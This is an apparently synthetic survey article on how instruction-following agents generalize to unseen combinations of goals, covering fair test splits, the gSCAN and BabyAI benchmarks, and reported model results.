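# Generalization of language-conditioned agents to unseen combinations of instructed goals

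## What counts as an unseen combination of goals, and how it is tested

A language-conditioned agent is a program or robot whose actions depend on a written instruction as well as on what it observes. Each part of an instruction multiplies the number of possible instructions. Four objects, four containers and four buttons already give 64 instructions of the form "put this in that, then press the button". *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) defines a small subset of English for a simulated grid world, and even that subset allows 2.48 × 10^19 instructions. Nobody can train an agent on all of them, so a useful agent has to carry out combinations that were not in its training.

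Suppose a robot arm has learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl, and has also learned to put the bowl on top of the cabinet. Its user now asks for the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. The robot has picked up the cream cheese many times and has placed something on the cabinet many times, but never one after the other. The example comes from Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, who found that robot models with about 95% success on their trained tasks reached at most 21% on recombined ones. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements.)

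An agent's policy is the learned rule that maps observation and instruction to action. Researchers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that scores how well the agent is following the instruction.

A component is a part of an instruction that can vary on its own: a colour, an object, a verb, an adverb, a destination or a whole sub-goal. A conjunction is an instruction that the agent satisfies only by satisfying all of its components. For example, given "cream cheese on the cabinet", the agent fails if it puts the bowl on the cabinet or the cream cheese in the bowl. An unseen combination is a set of components that each occurred in training but never together. Success on such combinations is called compositional generalization.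 To measure it, researchers divide the examples into a training set and a test set, called a split, and keep chosen combinations for the test. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the task beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) treats generalizing to unseen instructions as part of being an effective instruction follower.

### Four kinds of combination

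The simplest kind of unseen combination joins an attribute to an object. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, built gSCAN, a collection of commands for an agent on a grid of coloured shapes. In one of its splits, the training targets include red circles and blue squares, but red squares appear only in the background. The test commands send the agent to a red square, and the difficulty is in identifying it.

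Another gSCAN split tests a new combination of verb and adverb. Its training set has 68,700 examples with "pull" and 66,229 with "while spinning" (turning a full circle at every step), but none with both. The agent must interleave pulls with turns, which it has never done, but finding the target is no harder than before.

The cream cheese example is a third kind of unseen combination, which pairs an object with a destination. Li chose tasks whose grasping and placing locations both appear in the demonstrations, but no demonstration includes the path from one to the other.

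Lastly, an instruction can join two whole sub-goals, each of which would make sense alone. In BabyAI's language, sub-goals joined by "and" can be done in either order, as in "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you", while "then" and "after" specify the order. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train robot-arm policies on 50 single tasks and test them on 19 ordered pairs. A practical advantage of whole sub-goals is that experimenters can measure how often the agent succeeds at each one by itself, which they cannot do for properties such as "red" and "square".

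Other kinds of novelty are easy to confuse with these. An agent may fail because a word or object is new, or because the task is longer than any in training. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) separately tests recombining known parts, handling inputs beyond the trained length, and coping with synonyms. Ruis and colleagues likewise train a separate model to test length. Its training data include every possible instruction, but only in grids where the correct answer takes at most 15 actions. It is then tested on answers of up to 47 actions.

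Tests of unseen combinations sometimes change other things too. Eight of Li's twenty test tasks also add objects from other scenes or change the layout, so an agent may fail them for reasons that have little to do with recombination. Similarly, if an agent trains only on single tasks, "A, then B" is both a new combination and a longer instruction than any it has seen. Removing this confound requires training on other two-part instructions.

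### What a fair test needs

A failed test is evidence about the agent only if the training data made success possible. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define a fair split between training and test data. A split is fair if a simple learner would get the whole test right. This learner knows how the parts of an expression nest, and it memorizes from the training data what each operation returns for each input.

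Their smallest example has eight logical sentences. Each consists of a truth value, an "if … then" arrow, either "not" or an operator that changes nothing, and a second truth value. Training on four sentences is enough to work out the other four, provided that the training sentences apply the arrow to all four pairs of truth values and each of the two operators to both true and false. If one of those cases is missing, the training set doesn't fully define the arrow or one of the operators, so a wrong guess would not be the learner's fault.

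Instructions to robots seldom have such an exact grammar, so experiments with agents usually require only that every component occur in training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) adds that the components should occur about equally often in training and test, while the combinations should differ as much as possible. This rules out a split in which "spinning" occurs in training but only a handful of times.

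Researchers also need to test the agent on what it was trained to do. Ruis and colleagues use a random split, in which the commands are familiar and only the arrangement of the grid is new. Their baseline network carried out 97.69% of those commands exactly. Without that number, a poor score on red squares might just mean the network was bad at following commands in general.

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) meets these conditions about as well as any study. A simulated arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which gives the 64 instructions mentioned at the start. The researchers train on a subset that includes every object, container and button at least once, and report success on trained and held-out instructions side by side. All instructions have three parts, so length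 stays constant.

They also prove a bound on how much worse a policy can do on the test distribution $q$ than on the training distribution $p$. Write $l_i$ for one component of the instruction, $l_{-i}$ for the others, $z$ for the situation the robot is in, $a$ for its action, and $M$ for the largest possible loss (the error that training tries to reduce). Then

$$|\text{gap}| \le M\Big(\|q(l_i)-p(l_i)\|_1+\mathbb{E}\,\|q(l_{-i}\mid l_i)-p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\|_1+\mathbb{E}\,\|q(z,a\mid l)-p(z,a\mid l)\|_1\Big)$$

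where each $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, and the expectations are over training instructions. The first term measures how far the frequency of a component has changed, and a fair test keeps it small. The second measures how far its company has changed, which is the thing under test. The third covers changes in the situations and actions that go with an instruction. The experimenter has least control over that one, since an unfamiliar first step can leave the robot somewhere it has never been. Note that this is an upper bound. A large second term permits failure without predicting it, and a policy that ignores irrelevant parts of the instruction may do fine.

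### The comparison figure for sub-goals

Success on the red square is naturally compared with success on trained targets such as the blue square. Joined sub-goals need a different baseline, because even an agent that combines them perfectly can fail at any one of them. If the sub-goals succeed independently, the expected success rate is the product of their individual rates, or $p^k$ for $k$ sub-goals that each succeed with probability $p$. At 90% each, two sub-goals give 81% and five give 59%. An agent that scores 90% on single tasks and 81% on pairs has therefore shown no difficulty with combining them, and only a lower score on pairs would point to one.

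*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) scores the same language model answers in two ways, by the share of individual instructions followed and by the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. If failures are independent, the second score drops with each added instruction even when the first stays level. A decline in the second score is therefore weak evidence by itself that combining instructions makes each one harder to follow.

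Independence is only an approximation, but *Odds Law* (2026) derives limits on joint success that hold without it. Joint success is at least one minus the summed failure rates, and at most the success rate of the least reliable sub-goal. Two sub-goals at 90% must therefore both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, however their failures are related. If the pair succeeds only 60% of the time, dependence between failures cannot fully explain the drop, and at least one sub-goal has become less reliable than it was alone. For five sub-goals at 90%, the limits widen to 50% and 90%, so the comparison is much less informative.

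Failures can cluster simply because some test scenes are harder than others. If sub-goals always succeed in half of the scenes and each succeeds 80% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is 90%, but pairs succeed 82% of the time instead of the 81% predicted by the product rule. This effect grows over many steps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model agents on chains of dependent calls to software services, guards against part of it by estimating single-step success rates separately for each model and each simulated setting. Predicted and observed success still agree only for short chains. Both are about 84% at two steps, but at twenty steps the product rule predicts about 35% for the model GPT-5.5, which reached 72.7%. Some of that difference comes from the grading, since a chain can pass without repeating every intermediate check that the single tasks required.

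For physical tasks, multiplying the single-task success rates tends to give the opposite error, an overestimate of how often the chain succeeds. The second sub-task starts where the first one ends, and this handoff state may look nothing like the starting states in training. The humanoid robot in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Its single-task rates multiply to 89%, but in simulation the chain succeeded only 71% of the time. Dependence between failures could not explain a gap that large if the single-task rates had stayed the same in the chain. The robot got through the door in 85% of runs and reached the object in 83% of those. The doors stood at different angles, so the robot came out facing different ways, sometimes with the object out of view.

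That shortfall comes from combining goals, but there is no sign that the robot misunderstood the instruction. To locate such failures, Zhang and colleagues record how often the first sub-task succeeds and, among those runs, how often the second also succeeds. Multiplying the two rates gives the exact rate of success in the instructed order, without assuming that the sub-tasks are independent. These rates don't show whether the second step failed because of language or because of the state the first step left behind. To find out, the experimenter has to supply the correct instruction at the correct moment and see whether the robot still fails.

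### The policy that acts and the reward that judges

A learned reward can fail on unseen combinations, just as a policy can. BabyAI avoids this problem by using a hand-written program that checks whether the agent's actions satisfied the instruction and applies the same rules to any combination. Such a program is much harder to write for camera images of a kitchen, so researchers may train the reward instead. *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes this kind of reward as a function that takes observations and an instruction and returns a number. Another option is to compute the reward by a fixed rule from separate signals for the components. A policy that fails leaves the cream cheese in the bowl, but a learned reward that fails may score that outcome as a success, and a policy trained on it will learn to produce it.

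Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a reward network and a policy together in a grid world of movable blocks. The reward network learned what the agent should bring about, while the policy learned how to do it. The network was trained to tell examples of finished tasks from states that the agent had reached, and the agent received a reward whenever the network's probability that a state was finished rose above one half.

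The researchers held out a tenth of 990 instructions from training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. This is a fairly mild test, because nearly every pair of components probably still appeared somewhere in training. It also measured the agent's behaviour without scoring the reward network separately. A second experiment does distinguish the reward network from the policy. The researchers made red squares immovable, and success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward network and trained the policy further on its output, which raised success to 69.3%. The reward network had remained usable after the change while the policy had not, although this experiment changed the physics and used familiar instructions.

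Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, compared learning a policy with learning a reward, and tested both on new combinations. Their agent moved through simulated houses on commands such as "go to X" and "move X to Y", and one test set paired objects and locations in ways absent from training. One network learned a policy by copying the best possible actions. Another learned a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the reward until the behaviour that maximizes it resembles the demonstrator's. The copied policy succeeded on 40.3% of trained tasks and 19.6% of new ones, while behaviour planned from the learned reward succeeded on 66.9% and 51.9%. For "move X to Y" alone, success with the learned reward fell from 63.8% on trained tasks to 56.7% on new ones, a fairly small drop for new pairings of objects and locations.

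In one respect, the comparison favours the reward, because an exact planner with full knowledge of how each house responds to actions worked out the best behaviour for it, while the copied policy had to act zero-shot. When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with ordinary reinforcement learning, success was only 14.1% on the new combinations, even with extra guidance, and no better on the trained ones (12.9%). Reinforcement learning was failing to find good behaviour, however good the learned reward was. The reward itself also confused some objects and places with others, and it commonly gave credit for reaching the destination without putting the object down.

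## gSCAN: commands in a grid world

gSCAN leaves rewards out and tests only a policy, which learns by imitation. A network gets a written command and a map of a small grid world, and it has to write out every action needed to carry the command out. Ruis and colleagues built it as a successor to SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice", which a network translates into "jump jump". SCAN has no world for its commands to refer to, so the same words always call for the same actions. In gSCAN, "walk to the small circle" needs a different route on different grids, and a circle that is small on one grid may be the large one on another.

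The grid has six rows and six columns. The network receives it as a list of numbers for each cell rather than as a picture. The numbers mark the colour (red, green, blue or yellow), shape (circle, square or cylinder) and size (1 to 4) of any object in the cell, and whether the agent is there and which way it faces. A command consists of a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of one object and sometimes an adverb. The correct output is a sequence of actions, each of which is walk, push, pull, stay, turn left or turn right.

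When told to push or pull an object, the agent has to move it as far as it will go. Objects of size 1 or 2 are light and move one cell with each push, while objects of size 3 or 4 are heavy and need two pushes per cell. An adverb changes the whole action sequence. To walk "hesitantly", the agent pauses after each step. To walk "cautiously", it looks both ways before each step by turning left, right, right and left. To walk "while spinning", it makes four left turns before each step.

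The network has to learn these rules solely from more than 360,000 demonstrations. The score is the percentage of action sequences that match the target exactly, so one wrong action out of forty counts as a failure.

### The eight tests

One training set serves the random split and seven of the eight tests. Three of those seven change how a command picks out its object:

- **Red squares** are never the target in training, although they often stand in the background.
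- **Yellow squares** are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the command always calls them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". In the test, it also calls them yellow.
- **Relative size** uses circles of size 2. Training commands may call such a circle "the circle" or "the big circle". In the test it is the smallest circle on the grid, and the command calls it small.

The other four change what the agent has to do:

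- **South-west**: no training target lies to the south-west of the agent, but targets lie in every other direction.
- **Heavy objects**: the agent never pushes a square of size 3 in training. It does pull such squares (7,656 examples), and there are 32,738 examples of circles and cylinders of that size, which also need two pushes per cell.
- **"Pull while spinning"**: the verb and the adverb are both common in training, but never together.
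- **"Cautiously"** occurs in a single training example, so this test is closer to learning a new word than to recombining familiar ones.

The eighth test is the separate one for longer sequences, which uses a larger grid.

The 2020 baseline uses one recurrent network to encode the command, a convolutional network to encode the grid, and another recurrent network to produce the actions. Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, which creates extra training examples by swapping phrases that appear in similar contexts. For example, it might turn "walk to a red circle" into "walk to a red square" and change the grid to match.

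| Test | Held out of training | Baseline (%) | With GECA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | nothing but the grid layout | 97.69 | 87.60 |
| Yellow squares | "yellow" as a description of a square | 54.96 | 34.92 |
| Red squares | red squares as targets | 23.51 | 78.77 |
| South-west | targets south-west of the agent | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relative size | size-2 circles called "small" | 35.02 | 33.19 |
| Heavy objects | pushing size-3 squares | 92.52 | 85.99 |
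| "Cautiously" | all but one example | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "Pull while spinning" | this verb with this adverb | 22.70 | 11.83 |
| Longer sequences | answers of more than 15 actions | 2.10 | not tested |

Later networks overturned several of these scores, but the errors are still informative. When the command said "red square", the baseline succeeded 8% of the time, while picking an object at random would have given 17%. When the command said only "square" and the square happened to be red, success was 53%, about as good as a coin toss between the two objects on the grid. The relative-size score also came from guessing. If the command named a colour, the grid always held two circles of that colour, and the network chose correctly 53% of the time. (The yellow-square average means little, since its standard deviation over three training runs was 39 points.)

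GECA improves performance on red squares by adding them to the training data as targets, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. It leaves the action sequences unchanged, so it could not help with adverbs.

The agent failed differently on targets to the south-west, usually walking all the way west or all the way south and then failing to turn towards the target. It reached the correct row or column 63% of the time but never produced a correct action sequence. Adding training examples of "cautiously" barely improved performance on commands with that word. With 50 examples, the baseline still got only 4.6% of them right.

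### Attention in both directions

Several groups then designed networks for gSCAN. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) assembles a network from the grammatical structure of each command. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) makes the network's representation of each object depend on the command, and *Think before you act* (2020) adds a second training objective. These methods raised the score on red squares to between 68% and 81%.

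Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, did better with a fairly standard transformer, a network built from layers of attention. Attention sets how much each piece of the input influences the processing of every other piece. Earlier networks for gSCAN used it in one direction, so the words of the command affected which grid cells mattered. Qiu and colleagues also used it from the grid to the text. Their network scored 99.9% on yellow squares, 99.3% on red squares, 99.0% on relative size and almost 100% on heavy objects.

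To check that attention was responsible, they removed the connections between text and grid from the part of the network that reads the input. Success fell to 32% on red squares and 43% on relative size, but only to 97% on random commands, so an ordinary test set would hardly have shown the difference.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, worked out how attention can combine a colour with a shape. They trained a transformer with a single attention layer to find the object in a two-word description such as "red cylinder". The network gives each grid cell $i$ a score and picks the cell with the highest one. For cells that hold an object, the score is approximately

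$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

where $C$ is the set of words in the command, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that cell $i$ gives to word $j$, and $s_j$ is a number that belongs to the word. The product $\alpha_{ij}s_j$ is large if the object has the property that the word names, and small otherwise. So a red cylinder gets two large terms, a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one, and a green square gets none. The network can learn the term for "red" from red circles and the term for "cylinder" from blue cylinders, and the sum will then pick out a red cylinder that was never a target.

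That network did have trouble with one held-out object, the green square. Green squares appeared in its training grids but never as the target, and it did worse on them than on red circles, which did not appear in training at all. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that it had learned to treat green squares as wrong answers. When they cut the number of green squares in the background by about three quarters, success rose to 100%. This result suggests that seeing red squares in the background makes gSCAN's red-square test harder, which would also explain why the 2020 baseline scored below chance.

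The high scores may be partly due to easy descriptions. *ReaSCAN* (2021) points out that word order never matters in gSCAN commands, and that in a split meant to test colour and shape together, only 62.7% of the test examples require both. In the rest, one of the two is enough to find the target. This weakens the test, but a network that used only one property would still have to guess in most of the examples, so it could not reach 99%.

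### The right object in the wrong manner

Qiu and colleagues' transformer made no progress on the remaining three tests. It scored 0% on south-west, 0% on "cautiously" and 22% on "pull while spinning".

To find out why, they compared the agent's final position with the target's. The positions matched in 98% of cases for "cautiously" and 88% for "pull while spinning". The agent was finding the object but moving in the wrong manner, for example by leaving out some of the turns. For targets to the south-west, the agent never ended at the target but reached the right row or column in almost 80% of cases.

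Sikarwar and colleagues noted that final position is an imperfect measure, because an agent that pushes or pulls an object may correctly end up somewhere other than the target cell. For a more direct test, they added the target cell's number to the command, so the network no longer had to find the target. Their own transformer still scored 0% on south-west, 0% on "cautiously" and 23.4% on "pull while spinning", so identifying the target was not the obstacle.

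In all three tests, the answer itself contains an unfamiliar pattern. To recognize a red square, by contrast, the network must handle a new combination of inputs, but the walk to the square is like any other walk. "Pull while spinning" requires repeating four left turns followed by a pull, a pattern that no training answer contains. The heavy-object test also changes what the agent does, but the network has produced double pushes many times for other shapes.

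The position of the extra actions matters too. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) explain that when turning a corner, a spinning agent has to spin, turn towards its new direction, then walk, while a cautious agent has to turn, look both ways, then walk. A network that has learned only that "cautiously" adds some turns will put them in the wrong place half of the time or more, and under exact match, a sequence with any misplaced action counts as wrong.

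Length is also a confound in the "pull while spinning" test. The average answer has 43 actions, compared with 14 in training, according to *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023). If errors were independent, a network that got 96.5% of individual actions right would produce only about 22% of 43-action answers without a mistake. The low score might therefore reflect length as well as the new pairing. But length can't be the main obstacle, because Spilsbury and colleagues later got 80% on the same test.

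### Harder descriptions

Finding the object had become easy, so Qiu and colleagues made it harder with commands that describe the target by its relation to a second object, as in "a blue square north of a red circle". The grids include decoys, such as another blue square with a different relation to some other object. The data set has about 260,000 examples, and its tests again use combinations held out of training. For example, in the north test, training targets can be north-west or north-east of the second object but never directly north of it.

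| Held out of training | 2020 baseline (%) | Qiu and colleagues (%) | Same, without attention between text and grid (%) | Sikarwar and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 86.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| Red squares, in either role | 40.1 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 98.6 |
| Green square with blue circle | 86.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| Yellow squares as targets | 5.5 | 49.6 | 10.8 | 99.7 |
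| Target north of the other object | 81.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 | 99.5 |
| Target south-west of the other object | 81.8 | 49.5 | 87.1 | 96.5 |

The attention that had helped so much in gSCAN hurt performance in two of these tests. With it, the network did better on unseen colours and shapes but far worse on unseen directions. On directions seen in training, the network did slightly better with attention (about 95% against 93%), so Qiu and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted to those directions.

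Sikarwar and colleagues largely removed this trade-off with modest changes. The earlier transformer processed the grid with filters that each covered a small neighbourhood, which makes it hard to relate distant objects. Their model instead receives each cell as its own input, labelled with its row and column, and has extra layers that process the text and the grid separately. It still uses attention in both directions, which suggests that two-way attention was not harmful in itself.

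The same type of network scores 96.5% when "south-west", a new combination of "south" and "west", describes where an object is, but 0% when the agent has to walk south-west.

*ReaSCAN* uses even longer descriptions. For example, the agent may have to pull a blue circle that is in the same row as a small green square. Sikarwar and colleagues' transformer averaged 82% over ReaSCAN's seven tests, compared with 70% for the earlier transformer. When they gave their model the location of the target, it scored 99.9% on all seven. The difficulty is entirely in finding the object, because none of the tests requires a new pattern of actions.

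They also found that one of the seven tests was unfair, in much the same sense as Geiger and colleagues used the word. Its commands use "that is" twice. For example, the target might be a yellow circle that is in the same row as a red cylinder that is in the same column as a blue square. A human reader takes the last clause to describe the cylinder. But training commands with two conditions always join them with "and", and both conditions then describe the first object. Nothing in the training data shows that a second "that is" works differently. The network treated it as "and" in 93% of cases, which was reasonable given its training, and scored 27%. After training on some commands of this form, it scored 85.6% on commands with one more level of nesting.

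Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Syntax-Guided Transformers*, used a parser to find the grammatical links in each command and let each word attend only to the words linked to it. They also reused the same weights in every layer of the part that reads the input. On *ReaSCAN* commands with one more condition than any in training, success rose from 76% to 93%. The method did not help on gSCAN tests where the network had already read the command correctly. It again scored 0% on south-west and "cautiously", and 23.9% on "pull while spinning".

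Even the near-perfect scores depend on a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy on most tests dropped sharply when they trained on less than about 40% of the examples, or roughly 144,000, even though the training set has only 430 different commands. When they simplified the world by removing one shape, one colour and one adverb, the full training set shrank to about 110,000 examples, and the network needed more than 80% of them. They suggest this may be because a smaller vocabulary exposes the network to fewer combinations. The number of examples needed fell to around 90,000, but that is still over half the earlier requirement, for a much smaller language.

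### Progress on the adverbs

Two approaches have made real progress on "pull while spinning". Both give the network something beyond the original demonstrations of whole commands.

Ruis and Lake divided the work among four modules. One locates the agent and the target, one plans the route, one works out the pushes or pulls, and one rewrites the resulting sequence to fit the adverb. They trained each module separately to produce the correct intermediate answers. They also wrote a small formal language for adverb rules and used it to invent up to 150 new adverbs, compared with four in gSCAN.

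Neither the modular network nor the invented adverbs were enough alone for "pull while spinning". An undivided network still failed when trained on almost forty times as many adverbs as the original data contains. Together, the modular network and the invented adverbs improved on the best earlier results by 70 points on one of the two adverb tests and 40 on the other. The invented adverbs also had to resemble the tested one in how they changed the sequence. This is good evidence that a network can learn to apply an adverb to a new verb. But the researchers had to know how the task divides into parts and what kinds of rules its adverbs follow, and a robot's designers seldom know that much about the instructions it will get.

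Spilsbury and colleagues needed less knowledge of the rules. Their method, DemoGen, was first posted in 2023 and published in 2024. It writes its own examples for each test command before answering it:

1. A small language model produces variations on the command. For "pull the red circle while spinning", these might include "push the red circle while spinning" and "pull the red circle hesitantly".
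2. A transformer trained on the ordinary demonstrations works out actions for each variation, on the same grid as the test command.
3. A second transformer reads the 16 most plausible variations with their actions, and then answers the original command.

At every training step, the researchers randomly swapped the meanings of the action symbols, so the symbol for "walk" might stand for "turn right". The second transformer therefore couldn't memorize fixed sequences and had to infer the pattern from the examples it was given.

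DemoGen scored 80% on "pull while spinning", compared with 22% for an ordinary transformer. Its score fell to 18% without the symbol swapping, to 21% without examples that showed the verb, and to 30% without examples that showed the adverb. Training an ordinary transformer further on the generated examples left its score at 22%. DemoGen still scored 59% when GPT-3.5 had rewritten the commands in more natural English. According to Spilsbury and colleagues, one other method had scored higher on the original test, but it needed to be told the goal object during training, and its designers did not explain why it worked so well.

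DemoGen failed the other two hard tests, scoring 3% on south-west and 0% on "cautiously". Spilsbury and colleagues attribute this to the limits of symbol swapping. If the symbols for "push" and "pull" are swapped, spinning while pulling has the same form as spinning while pushing, which is common in the training data. But only 6% of the training data has the form needed to walk south-west under any swap, and only 0.0001% has the form needed for "cautiously". DemoGen therefore succeeded on "pull while spinning" because the training data contained close structural matches that swapping made usable. Even when given ideal examples, written with knowledge of the test, the transformer reached only 50% on south-west and 0% on "cautiously".

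### Language models and the limits of gSCAN

All of these scores come from mostly small networks trained from scratch on grid-world data. Sikarwar and colleagues' gSCAN network had about three million adjustable parameters. They also tested two large language models of the time, GPT-3 and Codex, on a simplified task in which the models only had to name the location of an object in a 3 × 3 grid written out as text. Codex got 95% of twenty questions right and GPT-3 got 65%. When the grid used invented words whose meanings the models had to infer from examples ("dax qon" for a red circle), Codex's score fell to 25% and GPT-3's to 30%. Adding worked reasoning to the prompt raised Codex's score to 70%.

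Those models are long out of date, and twenty questions is a small sample. Spilsbury and colleagues later gave their generated examples to LLaMA 3, a 2024 model from Meta, and found its performance reasonable. Even a high score from a current language model would be hard to interpret. gSCAN has been public since 2020, so the answers may be in the model's training data. A model trained on text about people spinning and pulling things also has knowledge that a network trained only on gSCAN's demonstrations lacks.

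Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) make a more basic criticism in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*. In gSCAN and *ReaSCAN*, the route usually follows directly once the agent knows the target, so these tasks require little search for a way to reach it. In their alternative, TranSGrid, a network sees two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must produce a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. Moves shift rows and columns or rotate blocks, and later moves can undo or hide the effect of earlier ones. Any sequence that produces the target board counts as correct.

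Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out boards but only 55.3% of boards built from moves that interact in this way. The gap remained for sequences no longer than those in training. Given all but the last move, the network succeeded about as often as on ordinary boards. TranSGrid contains no language, so it does not test instruction following, but the results suggest that a high gSCAN score is weak evidence that an agent can work out for itself how to achieve an unfamiliar combination of goals.

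gSCAN also gives the agent no reward and no feedback while it acts. The standard networks see the grid once, at the start, and then produce the whole sequence. If the agent walks too far west, nothing in its input changes to show the mistake. Recursive decoding, a 2022 method by Setzler, Howland and Phillips, supplies some of this missing feedback by updating the grid after each predicted action and letting the network read it again. In the comparison that Spilsbury and colleagues compiled, it has by far the best score for walking south-west, at 43.6%. Part of the failure on that test may therefore come from having to plan the whole walk blind, which agents trained by reward in simulated rooms do not have to do. Ruis and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. They expected that it might help with longer sequences, but probably not with finding the target or learning a word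 from a few examples.

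## BabyAI: instructions joined by "and", "then" and "after"

Unlike gSCAN's networks, a BabyAI agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next and can learn from a reward. Its instructions can also join several sub-goals, whereas a gSCAN command has a single target. However, the agent sees only part of its world, so it often has to search for an object before it can do anything with it.

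The world is a grid with either one small room or a maze of nine rooms, and it contains balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colours. The agent sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it, except for those behind walls. It can turn, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and open a door. Locked doors need a key of the same colour.

### Building and checking an instruction

Each clause of an instruction uses one of four verbs: "go to", "pick up", "open" or "put … next to". It describes an object by its type, with "a" or "the", and can add a colour and a location such as "on your left". The 2 articles, 7 colour options (including none) and 5 location options (including none) give 70 descriptions for each type of object.

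The total number of instructions follows from the grammar that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues defined. An agent can go to all four types of object (280 clauses), pick up three of them (210) and open only doors (70). "Put" needs a movable object and any second object, which gives 210 × 280 = 58,800 clauses. That makes $C = 59{,}360$ clauses altogether. "And" can join two clauses into a group, and "then" or "after" can join two groups, so the number of instructions is

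$$N = G + 2G^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19}, \qquad G = C + C^2$$

Nearly all of these instructions have four clauses. The language is huge because of its connectors. Without them, it would have fewer than 60,000 instructions.

Given the instruction "pick up the red ball and open a blue door, then go to the green key", the agent can do the first two sub-goals in either order but has to finish both before going to the green key. It can open any blue door. If the door is locked, the agent also has to find a blue key, which the instruction doesn't mention.

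BabyAI's built-in checker applies these rules and supplies the reward. An agent that completes the whole instruction in $n$ steps, out of at most $n_{max}$, receives $1 - 0.9\,n/n_{max}$. Otherwise it receives zero, even if it completes two of three sub-goals, so the reward doesn't indicate which part went wrong.

### High scores on the standard levels

BabyAI has 19 levels, ranging from one where the agent only has to walk to the sole object in a room to "BossLevel", which requires every skill. In 2018, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a separate network on each level, using a million demonstrations from a hand-written bot. The networks use FiLM, a method in which the instruction rescales the features the network extracts from its view.

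Success was 99.4% on single "go to" instructions in a maze and 95.4% when connectors could join them. On a level with all four verbs and location words, adding connectors reduced success from 97.9% to 87.7%. Success was 77% on BossLevel, which also requires unlocking doors without being told to.

The fall to 87.7% is larger than the extra sub-goals alone would explain. If an agent succeeds at each clause 97.9% of the time, it should complete four clauses at least 91.6% of the time, regardless of how its failures are correlated. Joining instructions therefore seems to have made some sub-goals harder. But each level had its own network trained on the same number of demonstrations, and the network for joined instructions had more to learn from them.

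Training on one level sometimes reduced the number of demonstrations needed to learn another. After learning "go to" in a single room, a network needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick up objects described by location, compared with 204,000 to 241,000 without that training. But a network trained first in a maze with only one object, where the agent can ignore the instruction, needed more demonstrations to learn "go to" in a full maze than a network with no earlier training.

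These scores are weak evidence of generalization to unseen combinations, because training and test missions come from the same distribution. Most of the long test sentences probably never appeared in training, since a million demonstrations can cover only a tiny part of the language. But the training missions paired each colour with each object many times, and each verb with each object it can take. The test is about as mild as that of Bahdanau and colleagues, who held out a random tenth of instructions.

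McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) point out in *FOSSIL* that many missions also don't require the skill their level is meant to test. BabyAI places the objects first, then generates an instruction about them. If the room has only one blue key, the agent can find "the blue key on your left" without knowing what "left" means. *FOSSIL* reports the same problem with joined instructions, blocked paths, locked doors and even mazes.

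### New pairs of colour and object

In *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) held out combinations of colour and object type in BabyAI's single-room "go to" level. Their training goals never included a red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box or yellow key, but every colour and every type of object appeared in other goals. They let the agent see the whole room to make planning easier.

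They suspected that a standard network might learn "red ball" as one unit, without learning what "red" and "ball" mean separately. Their own network compares the words with each attribute of an object separately, then multiplies the results. Its score for a grid cell is

$$S = \prod_a \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_w c_a \cdot g_w + \beta\Big)$$

where $c_a$ represents attribute $a$ of the cell (such as its colour), $g_w$ represents word $w$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The product is high only if every attribute matches. Training also penalizes links between words and attributes, so only the useful ones survive. Without this penalty, the network formed false links, such as one between "box" and blue.

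Spilsbury and Ilin measured how well each network located the goal with an F1 score, which is 1 if the network finds every goal without false alarms.

| Network | Trained pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Separate attributes, no penalty | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Separate attributes, with penalty | 0.951 | 0.951 |

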